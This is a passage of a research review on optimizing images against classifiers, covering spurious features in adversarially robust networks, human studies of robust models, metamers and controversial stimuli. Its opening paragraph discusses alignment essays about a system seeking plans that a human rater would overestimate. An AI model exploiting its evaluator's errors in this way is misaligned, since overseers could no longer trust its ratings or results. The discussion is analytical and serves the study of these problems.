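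Two other essays question whether an AI system has to search for the highest rating. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* calls a rating that withstands such a search "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". Its example is a system that cares only about how many diamonds a very smart person thinks a plan will produce, not about the diamonds themselves. Such a system has a reason to look for plans that the person would overestimate. *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* proposes that values guide the search for plans without being its target: "Values steer optimization; they are not optimized against." A liking for candy can lead to plenty of candy through many plans, even if it would respond wrongly to some strange input.

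This describes well how people usually act, but a trained system may act differently. A system that compares many plans and carries out the highest-scoring one is optimizing that score, whether or not anyone designed it as a maximizer. In the example, if a program draws members of the upper class at random and keeps the one with the highest log-odds, the one it keeps is at about 4.2 on average after a thousand draws and about 5.9 after a million. Each draw is an ordinary member of the class, but the one kept from a million is nearly as extreme as the optimum at 6.

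### Sampling, penalties and what they assume

If exaggeration comes from maximizing, the obvious remedy is to draw a random member of the class instead. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes maximizing and sampling as two uses of the same energy function $E(x)$. A program can search for the $x$ with the lowest energy or draw samples with probability proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$.

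Drawing samples doesn't help if the energy comes from the class score alone. In the example, using the log-odds as negative energy gives samples with density proportional to $e^{2x}$. If the range runs from −6 to 6, the average sample lies at about 5.5, almost as far out as the optimum. The energy also has to reflect how common an input is. Dai and Du describe a form that allows for this, the residual energy-based model,

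$$p(x) = p_0(x)\,\frac{e^{-\tilde E(x)}}{Z},$$

where $p_0$ is a base distribution, such as that of all natural images, $\tilde E$ is the remaining energy and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If $\tilde E(x)$ is $-\log p(y \mid x)$, the formula becomes Bayes' rule, and the samples are typical members of class $y$. In the example, they would be centred on 1, with the same spread as real members.

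The base distribution acts as a penalty for atypical inputs, since taking logarithms adds $\log p_0(x)$ to the class score. How well it works depends on the relative weight of the two terms. Suppose a developer gives the class evidence extra weight by multiplying the density of the upper class by $e^{2\gamma x}$. The result is again a normal distribution with variance 1, but its mean is

$$1 + 2\gamma.$$

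With $\gamma = 2.5$, the samples are centred on 6, so sampling alone does not prevent exaggeration once the weight is too high. Diffusion models that follow a classifier's gradient have a similar setting, and turning it up too far produces bizarre images.

One could also keep the penalty and maximize instead of sampling, with no extra weight on the class evidence. In high dimensions, the maximum would be too average to be typical, even though the maximum of 1 in the example looks ideal. If a class has 3,072 independent features with variance 1, nearly all its members lie about 55 from the mean, but the penalized maximum is the mean itself. For dogs, the mean would be something like the blur from averaging thousands of photographs. Sampling avoids this because samples have the variety of real members.

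Stopping early is simpler than either. A search that starts at −1 and stops when the classifier is 90% confident ends at about $x = 1.1$, close to the most typical value. This works because the classifier in the example is perfect. When Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli stopped their searches at the same confidence on real networks, most of the results were unrecognizable. A short search limits exaggeration, but it can end at an input near the seed that the classifier wrongly assigns to the class.

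Sampling and penalties both depend on the estimate of $p_0$ being accurate wherever the search goes. If the estimate is learned, maximizing the penalized total favors inputs where it is too high. The joint energy-based model that labeled static more confidently than photographs shows that such models can fail on simple inputs. Dai and Du recommend adding energies together for problems such as steering a robot along plausible paths to a new destination, but they note that success depends on how accurate each energy is, how the energies are scaled against each other, and whether the program can search or sample the combination.

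The remedies also work only if a typical answer is good enough. That is nearly always true for a picture of a face, but it may not be for a plan, because a plan much better than anything people have tried is atypical by definition and the penalty counts against it. The critics of Grace's analogy raised this objection to planners that stay close to human behaviour. A defender answered that a planner could keep learning from outcomes predicted by its own model of the world, so that new kinds of plan would gradually become typical. The model that rates the plans would then also need retraining, with correct labels for plans unlike any that people have seen. People can judge almost perfectly whether a picture shows a face, but they are much less reliable at judging whether an unfamiliar plan would turn out well.

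## Can a recognizable optimum rest on the wrong feature?

A search can raise the dog score by exaggerating part of a dog, for example by giving it three snouts, or by adding something that tends to appear with dogs, such as grass. Researchers call a feature spurious if it tends to appear with a class in the data but is not part of what the class means.

Santurkar and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to turn photographs of horses into zebras and zebras into horses. Their classifier trained with the L-infinity norm apparently associated "horse" with blue sky, so raising the "horse" score of zebra photographs did not turn the zebras into horses. Conversion worked in both directions with a classifier trained on the same data with the L2 norm.

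They explain that a search can add only features the network has learned, and that a network may learn backgrounds instead of objects if its task is too easy. They don't consider this a fundamental barrier, because richer and harder training data should force the network to learn more about the animals. They also show conversions by a robust network trained on all of ImageNet, but these conversions are to "zebra" and so don't test the direction that had failed.

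### Why a background survives adversarial training

Adversarial training discourages a network from using features that an attack can erase or fake within the budget, but a large background is too big for an attack to do either. Suppose that sky fills the top half of a 224-pixel photograph and that its blue values are 0.3 higher than a hillside's would be. To erase the difference, an attacker has to change 25,088 values by 0.3 each, a change with an L2 norm of about 47.5. The training budget for the L2 horse-and-zebra network was 5. Erasing an eye that covers 10 by 10 pixels and differs from the surrounding fur by 0.3 in all three colours takes a change of only about 5.2. Training against attacks could therefore make a network rely less on the eye and more on the sky.

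Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, worked out when this happens in a linear model, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Some of the features, the core ones, determine the correct answer, and others are only correlated with them. They proved that the average squared error under attack is

$$c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \left(c_1\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\right)^2,$$

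where $\theta$ is the list of weights, $\sigma_\theta$ is the typical error without an attack, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The attack thus adds a penalty on the size of the weights. For an L2 attack, $\|\theta\|_q$ is the L2 norm of the weights, and for an L-infinity attack it is the sum of their absolute values.

Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature both equal the label throughout the training data. Weights of 1 and 0 predict the label perfectly, and so do weights of 0.5 and 0.5. L2 training favours the second pair because using both features forces the attacker to divide the budget between them. The L2 norm of the weights falls from 1 to about 0.71. An L-infinity attacker can change both features by the full amount, so its effect depends on the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 1 for both pairs, so L-infinity training doesn't favour adding the spurious feature. But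 if the spurious feature varies on three times the scale, a weight of 1/3 on it alone predicts just as well, and L-infinity training favours it too.

### Do robust networks rely more on backgrounds?

Moayeri and colleagues then compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with standard networks of the same design. They trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks at each of five L2 perturbation limits from 0.25 to 5 and five L-infinity limits from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

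In one test, ImageNet-9, objects from nine broad classes appear on backgrounds taken from another photograph of either the same class or a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two cases measures how much a network depends on the background. In the other test, Waterbirds, networks classify birds as land birds or water birds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images but only half of the test images. For this test, the researchers retrained only the last layer of each network.

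| Test | L2-trained networks with a larger gap than the standard one | L-infinity-trained networks with a larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

On ImageNet-9, random backgrounds caused a relative drop in accuracy of 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50 and 18.9% for the ResNet-50 trained with an L2 budget of 5. The drop generally grew with the training budget. The evidence that adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds is therefore strong for L2 training and roughly evenly split for L-infinity training.

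Noise tests gave a similar result. The researchers used RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into the classes of CIFAR-10. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds* (2022) describes the masks that outline the object in each photograph. When the researchers added noise to either the object or the background, networks trained with larger budgets were relatively less sensitive to noise on the object, whichever norm was used in training. On ImageNet with all 1,000 classes, this held only for L2 training.

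Robust networks are also less accurate on ordinary photographs. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites earlier evidence that more accurate networks rely less on backgrounds, so lower accuracy may partly explain the robust networks' reliance on them. To allow for this, Moayeri and colleagues compared two kinds of difficult image. On images with blur or noise, which degrade object and background alike, the robust networks lost accuracy roughly in proportion to their accuracy on ordinary photographs. They lost more than that on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in people's homes. However, ObjectNet also varies viewpoint and rotation, so backgrounds may not account for the whole loss.

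Another experiment shows that a wrong feature can make a network harder to attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green by raising one colour channel by 0.25. Most images from five of the classes were red, and most from the other five were green. They trained networks on these images without adversarial attacks. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. The gain under attack was up to four times the gain on images that had not been attacked. Removing a tint takes an L2 change of about 8, which is 16 times the usual CIFAR-10 attack budget.

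Adversarial training doesn't always favour spurious features. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied linear classifiers on synthetic data. They found that small L-infinity perturbations reduced reliance on the spurious feature when it was moderately correlated with the label. When the correlation was strong, the perturbations reduced this reliance only if the core feature separated the classes more clearly than the spurious one. This may explain why some of the L-infinity networks depended less on backgrounds than standard networks did, which the earlier theory could not. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure how clearly a feature separates the classes in real photographs.

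### Using optima to find wrong features

In the horse case, the failed pictures revealed the problem. Several groups have since used the optima of robust networks to look for such errors.

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) introduces Barlow, a tool that looks for patterns in a classifier's mistakes. Barlow runs each photograph through a separate robust ResNet-50 and records the activations in the next-to-last layer. It then uses small decision trees to find the activations that best predict when the classifier under study will be wrong. To learn what an activation responds to, a person looks at the photographs that raise it most, heatmaps of where in each photograph it is active, and "feature attacks", which are the same photographs altered over 500 search steps to raise the activation further.

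In Barlow's analysis of a standard ResNet-50, the error rate on purses rose from 30.9% to 41.8% when a feature that seemed to respond to buckles was weak. Among photographs that the network labelled as Rhodesian ridgebacks, a breed of dog, the error rate rose from 20.9% to 31.8% when a dog-collar feature was weak. The network gave too much weight to buckles, which are a genuine feature of many purses, and to collars, which are not part of a dog.

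The researchers had 312 crowd workers assess 1,200 of these visualizations. When asked which view helped most, the workers chose the heatmaps in 43% of answers, the feature attacks in 18% and both in 32%. Fourteen machine learning practitioners at Microsoft also tried the tool, and one of them concluded that a feature behind "seat belt" actually detected hair.

Barlow can find a wrong feature only if it leads to mistakes. A network that recognizes ducks by the water around them makes no mistakes on ducks until it is shown one on land. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) therefore started with the features that contribute most to each class's score in a robust network, whether or not they cause errors. Five crowd workers judged whether each feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. A feature counted as spurious if at least three workers chose a separate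 object or the background.

The optima helped where a heatmap was ambiguous. For one feature, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the feature attack showed that the feature responded to the wires. Singla and Feizi then tested a standard ResNet-50 by adding noise to parts of photographs. Without noise, it recognized 95.4% of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6.

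Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the labels to all 1,000 classes. For 15 classes, all five features were spurious. One feature, which probably responds to mountains, was core for "volcano" and "valley" but spurious for "ski" and "marmot". They also scored how much networks rely on core regions by comparing accuracy when noise is added outside those regions with accuracy when it is added to them. Adversarial training lowered the average score for ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38.

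In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) used a stricter criterion and looked for spurious features that are enough on their own to make a network predict the class. They split each class's logit into a sum of components, each capturing one way the training photographs of that class differ. They then started from a plain grey image and searched within an L2 distance of 30 for the image that maximized a single component. The starting image contains no objects, so any that appear must come from the network. Maximizing one component of the "hummingbird" logit produced a bird feeder and no bird. A feeder is visible in 15% of the training photographs of hummingbirds, and part of one is visible in another 15%.

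A machine learning researcher spent about 13 hours looking at ten components per class. A component counted as spurious if its optimum mainly showed something other than the class, the five training photographs that activated it most also contained that thing, and the heatmaps fell mostly outside the class object. The researcher found 337 such components, and a second person's check reduced the number to 322.

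| Study | Classes examined | Features judged spurious | Classes affected | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and Feizi | 232 | 160 of 1,160 | 93 | Five crowd workers per feature |
| Singla and colleagues | 1,000 | 630 of 5,000 | 357 | Five crowd workers per feature |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | 1,000 | 322 of about 10,000 | 233 | One researcher, checked by a second person |

Neuhaus and colleagues then searched nine million photographs for ones that contained the spurious feature but not the class. Their robust network and three standard ones all labelled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. They labelled some feeders as hummingbirds even though the feeders had bees on them and "bee" is also an ImageNet class. The researchers kept only photographs on which all four networks agreed, so the examples show that the error exists but not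 how often it occurs.

This is also good evidence that optima can be informative. A feature found by a search that started from a plain grey image turned out to determine how networks label real photographs, even networks without adversarial training.

Later work uses similar searches to find and correct errors. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) discusses counterfactuals, which are images altered in a meaningful way, but as little as possible, to change a classifier's prediction. In its example of a classifier for smiling faces, the search made a watermark more opaque and left the mouth unchanged, which suggests that the classifier had learned to use the watermark.

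*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) altered images toward randomly chosen classes, then trained new networks on the altered images with those classes as labels. The original content was unrelated to the labels, so the networks could learn the classes only from the alterations. Networks trained on ordinary adversarial perturbations relied heavily on backgrounds, so the perturbations must have carried background features. Networks trained on plausible counterfactuals relied more on the animal and did better on Waterbirds than networks with standard training.

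### Does richer data solve the problem?

Santurkar and colleagues expected richer data to prevent cases like the blue sky. ImageNet is far richer than a collection of horses and zebras, yet hundreds of its classes have a known spurious feature. Tests by Neuhaus and colleagues show that larger data sets do help. For each of 100 spurious features, they collected 75 photographs that contained the feature but not the class. The score in the table is the chance that a network gives a higher class probability to a random image of the class than to one of these photographs. A perfect network would score 1. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes, and LAION-2B is a very large collection of images with captions.

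| Network | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| ViT-L (CLIP) | LAION-2B, then ImageNet | 88.2% | 0.912 |

The robust network scored low partly because the researchers used it to find the photographs. But a second robust ResNet-50, which they did not use for the selection, scored only 0.651. Neither result isolates the effect of robust training, because the standard networks in the table are much more accurate and have different designs.

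Training on ImageNet-21k probably helps because some of the spurious features, including flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, have their own classes there. A network that has to label a feeder correctly is penalized for calling it a hummingbird. Even so, "flagpole" and "bookshop" remained strongly affected after this training.

Adding images without such labels may help less. CLIP networks learn from huge numbers of captioned images, but Singla, Moayeri and Feizi found that CLIP transformers used without further training relied less on core regions than any other kind of network they tested. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) reports that in most of the 11 data sets it examined, over half the images contained spurious attributes. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) points out that standard tests of large vision-language models don't check whether spurious features cause the models' errors.

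### When a dog appears on grass

If an image optimized for "hummingbird" shows a feeder but no bird, the error is easy to see. If an image optimized for "dog" shows a dog on a lawn, people will name it correctly and have no reason to question the grass, since dogs often stand on grass. The image shows that the network uses features of dogs, but it doesn't rule out that the network also uses other features, such as the grass.

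Grass in the picture may be left over from the seed, so it does not prove an error either. Comparing the optimum with its seed shows whether the search added the grass. Finding out how much the grass affects the network's output requires removing the grass and, separately, the dog. In the table, "dog" and "grass" are 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent.

| Score the network has learned | Dog on grass | Dog without grass | Grass without dog |
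|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| max(dog, grass) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(dog, grass) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| average of dog and grass | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four networks give a dog on grass their highest possible score. Removing the grass reveals the network that needs both features, but not the one that accepts either. Removing the dog does the reverse. The drakes illustrate the first test, since the network often failed once noise covered the water, and the bird feeders illustrate the second.

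The method of removing a feature affects the result. If a black patch covers a dog, the outline may still reveal the dog, and networks rarely see black patches in training. Singla and Feizi used noise to avoid such unfamiliar images, but noise leaves the object partly visible. Real photographs without the feature avoid both problems but are slow to collect. With an optimum, one could instead restore the seed's pixels in one region at a time and measure how far the score falls.

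A fall in the score after the grass disappears can be reasonable, because context is often useful evidence. People use it too. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi give the example of a matchstick hidden by the glare of its own flame, which is itself good evidence of a match. Relying on context becomes a problem when a network misses a plainly visible dog or reports one where there is only a lawn.

One can also remove a feature from the network instead of the picture. Neuhaus and colleagues did this without retraining, by cancelling any positive contribution from the spurious components to a class's logit. The robust network's score in their test rose from 0.630 to 0.763, and its ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. Some of the lost accuracy came from test photographs labelled "puck" or "balance beam" in which the object was often not visible, so the network had been relying on spurious features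 to classify them correctly.

This correction applies only to features that people have found. Singla and Feizi inspected five features per class, and spurious ones were more common among those ranked fourth and fifth, so inspecting lower-ranked features would probably reveal more. Their method may also miss features that occupy no particular region of the image, such as a person's gender or race, because neither a heatmap nor an optimum shows them clearly.

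## Do people and robust models agree on images built to test them?

The researchers who made most of the pictures discussed so far also judged what the pictures showed. Someone who knows the target was "dog" will find a dog more easily than someone who doesn't. Several groups have therefore shown specially built images to people who did not know the target and compared their answers with those of robust networks. How well people and networks agree depends heavily on how each group built its images.

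### Digits that changed while the answer stayed the same

Robust training teaches a network to keep its answer when an image is changed in any way within a set size limit, which is right only if people would keep theirs too. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) tested whether they would on MNIST. The same team extended the experiment in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), adding larger changes, images altered by hand and a certified classifier.

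An ordinary attack looks for a change that alters the network's answer but not people's. This experiment needed the reverse, a small change that alters people's answer, and the program that made the images did not consult the networks under test:

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8.
2. Slightly rotate, shift and stretch the training images of other digits, and find the one that comes closest to the test digit.
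3. Change the test digit towards that image, either by altering as few pixels as possible or by altering each pixel by at most 0.3 or 0.4.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of people chose the same new digit. The method that altered few pixels succeeded for 55 of 100 digits and changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. With an L-infinity limit of 0.3, the program succeeded for 21% of digits, and a researcher who altered 50 digits by hand succeeded for 26%. With a limit of 0.4, the program succeeded for 37% and the researcher for 88%. So even within 0.3, the limit that Mądry and colleagues used for training, at least a fifth of the digits can be altered so that most people see a different digit.

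The next table shows how often each network gave the digit that people saw after the program's successful changes. The L0 network had a defence against changes to a few pixels.

| Network | Few pixels changed | L-infinity 0.3 | L-infinity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 58% | 14% | 18% |
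| Analysis by synthesis, black-and-white version | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| L0 defence | 38% | 19% | 27% |

Every robust network agreed with people less often than the undefended one did. At a perturbation size of 0.3, the network trained with the L-infinity norm was wrong every time because it kept the old label, as it had been trained to do.

The certified classifier came with a proof that it gives at least 87% of test digits their correct original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On images the program changed by up to that limit, the classifier agreed with the original labels 96% of the time and with people's labels 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof is still valid, but it guarantees that the classifier will give the original label even when people no longer think that label is correct.

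Some of these percentages rest on very few images, since only 21 of the program's changes succeeded at 0.3. The comparison also depends on which undefended network is used. In the 2019 paper, the undefended network agreed with people on 54% of the images with few changed pixels, slightly less often than two of the robust networks, and on none of the L-infinity images. Better evidence comes from networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained in the same way with budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the budget, the less often the network agreed with people about the altered digits, and even budgets below 0.1 reduced agreement somewhat. Networks trained at 0.2 also agreed with people less often than undefended ones did on changes of 0.3 or more, although robustness itself barely extends past the training budget on MNIST.

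### Why no single budget works

Tramèr and colleagues explain the results as a trade-off. For an image $x$, let

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : \text{people see a different class in } x+\delta\}$$

be the size of the smallest change that alters what people see. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. Moving the 3 sideways by one pixel can change more than 20 pixels, yet it is still a 3. If a network is robust only to changes of fewer than 20 pixels, the sideways move may fool it. If it is robust to all larger changes as well, it has to call the 5 a 3.

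Avoiding the trade-off would require a distance measure that places every 3 closer to all other 3s than to anything that is not a 3. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. With such a measure and one labelled example per class, a program could classify every new image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example. The result applies to any distance, including perceptual ones such as LPIPS, although a better distance can make the conflict rarer.

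Tramèr and colleagues use a simple model to show how networks trained with too large a budget can still do well on ordinary test digits. One input value is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign determines the true class. Another is 1 or −1 and almost always has the same sign as the first in the collected data, but in the wider world the signs match little more often than chance. A classifier that uses only the larger value is nearly perfect on the data and withstands any L-infinity change below 1. But a change of just over 0.5 can reverse the true class without changing the classifier's output. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be such a feature, because it helps to identify 8s and small changes to each pixel barely affect it. The blue sky behind horses is similar, since an attack cannot easily remove it.

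Randomly varying the misleading feature during training should help. When the researchers added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often about the altered digits. With large perturbation budgets, they still agreed less often than an undefended network did.

These experiments used MNIST because it is the only common data set on which networks withstand large changes, but the same conflict exists for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change with an L2 norm of 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. ImageNet networks are usually trained on changes with a norm of at most 3, but one network in Kaufmann and colleagues' comparison was trained with a limit of almost 19.

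A search for an optimum would not reveal these errors, since a network that calls some 5s "3" can still produce a perfect 3.

### Images that a layer treats as equal

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tests each stage of a network leading to its final answer, whereas an altered digit tests the answer itself. The term "metamer" comes from research on perception, where it means physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations in a chosen layer as a natural image does.

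To make one, the researchers started from noise and adjusted the pixels for 24,000 steps to minimize

$$\frac{\|A - A'\|}{\|A\|},$$

where $A$ is the list of activations for the photograph and $A'$ the list for the image being adjusted. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched far better than those of random pairs of images and the network gave it the same class as the photograph. Because each layer computes its output from the one before, a close match at one layer carries through to the final answer.

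Feather and colleagues used a method close to the reconstruction experiments of Engstrom and colleagues and of Nanda and colleagues, but the task was harder. Nanda and colleagues had people compare a result with photographs, which they could do from colour and layout alone. Feather and colleagues showed each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, and asked people to choose among 16 categories such as "bear" or "bicycle". The analysis included 270 people across 12 experiments, and most of them classified 400 images each. People in an earlier laboratory version classified 89% of natural photographs correctly, and online participants did at least as well.

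For standard networks, people recognized metamers of the early layers, which closely resembled the original photographs. Recognition then fell from layer to layer and ended close to the 6% expected from guessing. Networks trained on much more data, trained without labels, or trained to rely less on texture did no better.

Adversarial training made metamers of the deeper layers significantly easier to recognize in all five networks the researchers first tested. Training on random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Adding a roughness penalty to the search also made a standard network's metamers easier to recognize, but by less than adversarial training did. The benefit therefore comes from the network and not just from a smoother search, which is good evidence for the favourable reading. Still, for every network, people recognized metamers of the late layers less often than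 photographs, and their scores were probably higher than they would have been with free naming because they chose from only 16 options.

Feather and colleagues then asked whether more robust networks have more recognizable metamers. Across 26 networks the correlation was 0.73, but it came mostly from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. With so few networks, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6, so a moderate link remains possible. Two modified versions of AlexNet, an older network design, give more direct evidence that recognizability depends on more than robustness. One filtered out fine detail before each reduction in resolution, and the other began with fixed filters modelled on the visual cortex. They were about equally robust, but people recognized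 the first network's metamers far more often, mainly those of its middle layers.

A network can have one of these properties without the other because they concern different errors. Robustness requires the network to keep an image in its "dog" class if people cannot tell it from a dog photograph. A network passes the metamer test only if the images it treats like a dog photograph also look like a dog to people. Adding missing dog images to the class does not remove the images that are not of dogs.

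Like people, other networks mostly failed to recognize a standard network's late metamers, and their recognition rates closely tracked people's. Adversarial training raised both rates. Much of what adversarial training removes therefore seems to be peculiar to a single network, such as a pattern that only that network treats as irrelevant. Researchers could use other networks to screen images inexpensively before showing them to people.

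A network can pass the metamer test without having learned anything, because a layer that copied its input would have perfectly recognizable metamers. A network can also pass because the search missed metamers that people would not recognize, as Nanda and colleagues' second search suggested. *MAME*, a newer method, includes people's feedback in the search.

### Images on which two networks disagree

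A test is most informative when rival hypotheses predict different results. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, built images with this in mind. To make two networks A and B disagree about whether a picture shows a 7 or a 3, they started from noise and searched for the image that maximizes

$$\min\{p_A(7),\; 1-p_A(3),\; p_B(3),\; 1-p_B(7)\}.$$

This score is high only if network A confidently detects a 7 and no 3, while network B confidently detects a 3 and no 7. At least one of the networks is therefore wrong, whatever people see in the image. Researchers don't have to choose the correct label beforehand or limit how much the image changes.

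The two-value model from earlier shows the advantage. Maximizing the wrong score, $\max(a, b)$, can miss the error. To find an input where this score is high but the correct score, $a$, is low, we can maximize the smaller of $\max(a, b)$ and $1-a$. The maximum is at $(0, 1)$, the input that exposes the error.

Golan and colleagues compared nine MNIST models, including two adversarially trained networks and the analysis-by-synthesis model of Schott and colleagues. Thirty people saw 100 ordinary test digits and 720 controversial images, 20 for each of the 36 pairs of models. For each image, they rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present. They could give several digits a high rating or reject all ten, which a forced choice would not allow.

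When both models were ordinary classifiers, the images usually looked meaningless, so people's answers contradicted both. If one model had been adversarially trained with the L2 norm, the images contained traces of digits, and people tended to agree with that model's labels. But when an ordinary or adversarially trained classifier was paired with a generative model, the image almost always clearly showed the digit that the generative model assigned to it. Analysis by synthesis predicted people's ratings best, whether the search started from noise or from real digits. A classifier trained on many extra images without digits still classified meaningless pictures as digits.

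The search probably produces clear digits in these contests because the generative model accepts fewer images and so determines what the picture looks like. An ordinary classifier accepts a huge variety of images as a 3, including some that look like a 7, whereas the generative model accepts only images close to one it can generate. This fits the earlier finding that ordinary networks assign high confidence to very large sets of images.

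In Tramèr and colleagues' experiment, however, analysis by synthesis agreed with people on only 14% to 18% of the digits altered in the L-infinity norm. This is compatible with the earlier result, because when many pixels change faintly, the image the model generates for the old digit can remain the closest match even after people start to see another digit. The model that best matches people on one set of test images can therefore match them poorly on another.

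In a second experiment, on CIFAR-10, a joint energy-based model explained people's answers best, although none of Golan and colleagues' models explained them fully on either data set. Augustin and colleagues found that a model of this type was more confident about static than about photographs, so its lead is as much evidence of the other models' weakness as of its own strength.

Later work on faces confirms that ordinary images can hide differences between models. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) compared six networks that shared one design but had learned different tasks. In the study, 864 people arranged pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked. All six networks predicted people's judgements roughly equally well when the faces were synthetic, front-facing and randomly chosen.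 When the researchers chose pairs to make the networks disagree, two networks did clearly worse than the rest, including one that had learned to identify the same kind of synthetic faces used in the test.

Golan and colleagues' results favour models that learn what images look like, but the models they compared also differed in design. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* varies only the training objective. It uses eleven joint energy-based models that give weight $\alpha$, from 0 to 1, to modelling images and weight $1-\alpha$ to classifying them. The study compares these models with people on six existing data sets, and an intermediate $\alpha$ gives the best match on each. The best $\alpha$ is about 0.3 for predicting which parts of a photograph people find informative, about 0.8 for predicting how people divide over ambiguous CIFAR-10 images, and near the middle of the range for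 the other four data sets.

The evidence for a peak is weaker on one of the six data sets, whose images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. People classify these images by shape about 96% of the time. The paper puts the best weight near the middle, but also reports that the models' reliance on shape kept rising with $\alpha$, to almost 70%. It leaves the fully generative model out of a related analysis because that model had not learned to classify. None of the six data sets consists of images made by optimizing the models' own scores, so the study does not show whether a mixed model would also have better optima.

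### Changes that alter what people see

While the experiments described so far mostly looked for disagreement, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether changes that alter a robust network's answer also alter people's. They used one ResNet-50 with standard training and others with adversarial training at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. For photographs from nine broad classes, such as dogs, frogs and crabs, they used each network to search for a change, of L2 size up to 30, that would alter its answer. Online participants saw each image for 0.2 seconds and chose one of the nine classes.

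Changes found with the standard network had almost no effect on people. With the network trained at a budget of 3, changes of size 30 made about 90% of people's answers differ from the original class. When the search aimed at a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. Mixing the photograph with a real picture of the target class, up to the same distance, had no such effect, so the changes found with the network were unusually efficient at altering what people see. The disruption was about the same for any viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds.

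This is the best direct evidence for the favourable reading, because the people did not know the targets and the search changed the images ten times as much as training had. A change of 30 is also close to the limit of 40 that Santurkar and colleagues used to synthesize ImageNet pictures. Guessing explains little of the result. Even if everyone who did not recognize the target had guessed evenly among the nine classes, people would have recognized it about 55% of the time.

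The changes are small only compared with the distance between two photographs. Spread evenly, a change of 30 alters each pixel value by about 20/255, which is visible, and Tramèr and colleagues needed a change of only 19 to turn a goldfinch into a pineapple. A change had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as those of a second robust network of the same type. Between those two sizes, the network must assign many images to a new class while people still see the old one. The targeted changes also failed 40% of the time at the largest size.

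Gaziv and colleagues also started the search from other images. People chose the target 55% of the time when the search started from arbitrary photographs collected online, and 70% of the time when it started from uniform noise. This partly answers why Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli got so few recognizable images from noise. A search from noise can succeed if the network had L2 training and the search can use a large budget. But for some classes, the images made from noise were often unconvincing. Noise contains no other object to compete with the target, and people had to choose one of nine answers, so they would probably have named the class less than 70% of the time without prompting.

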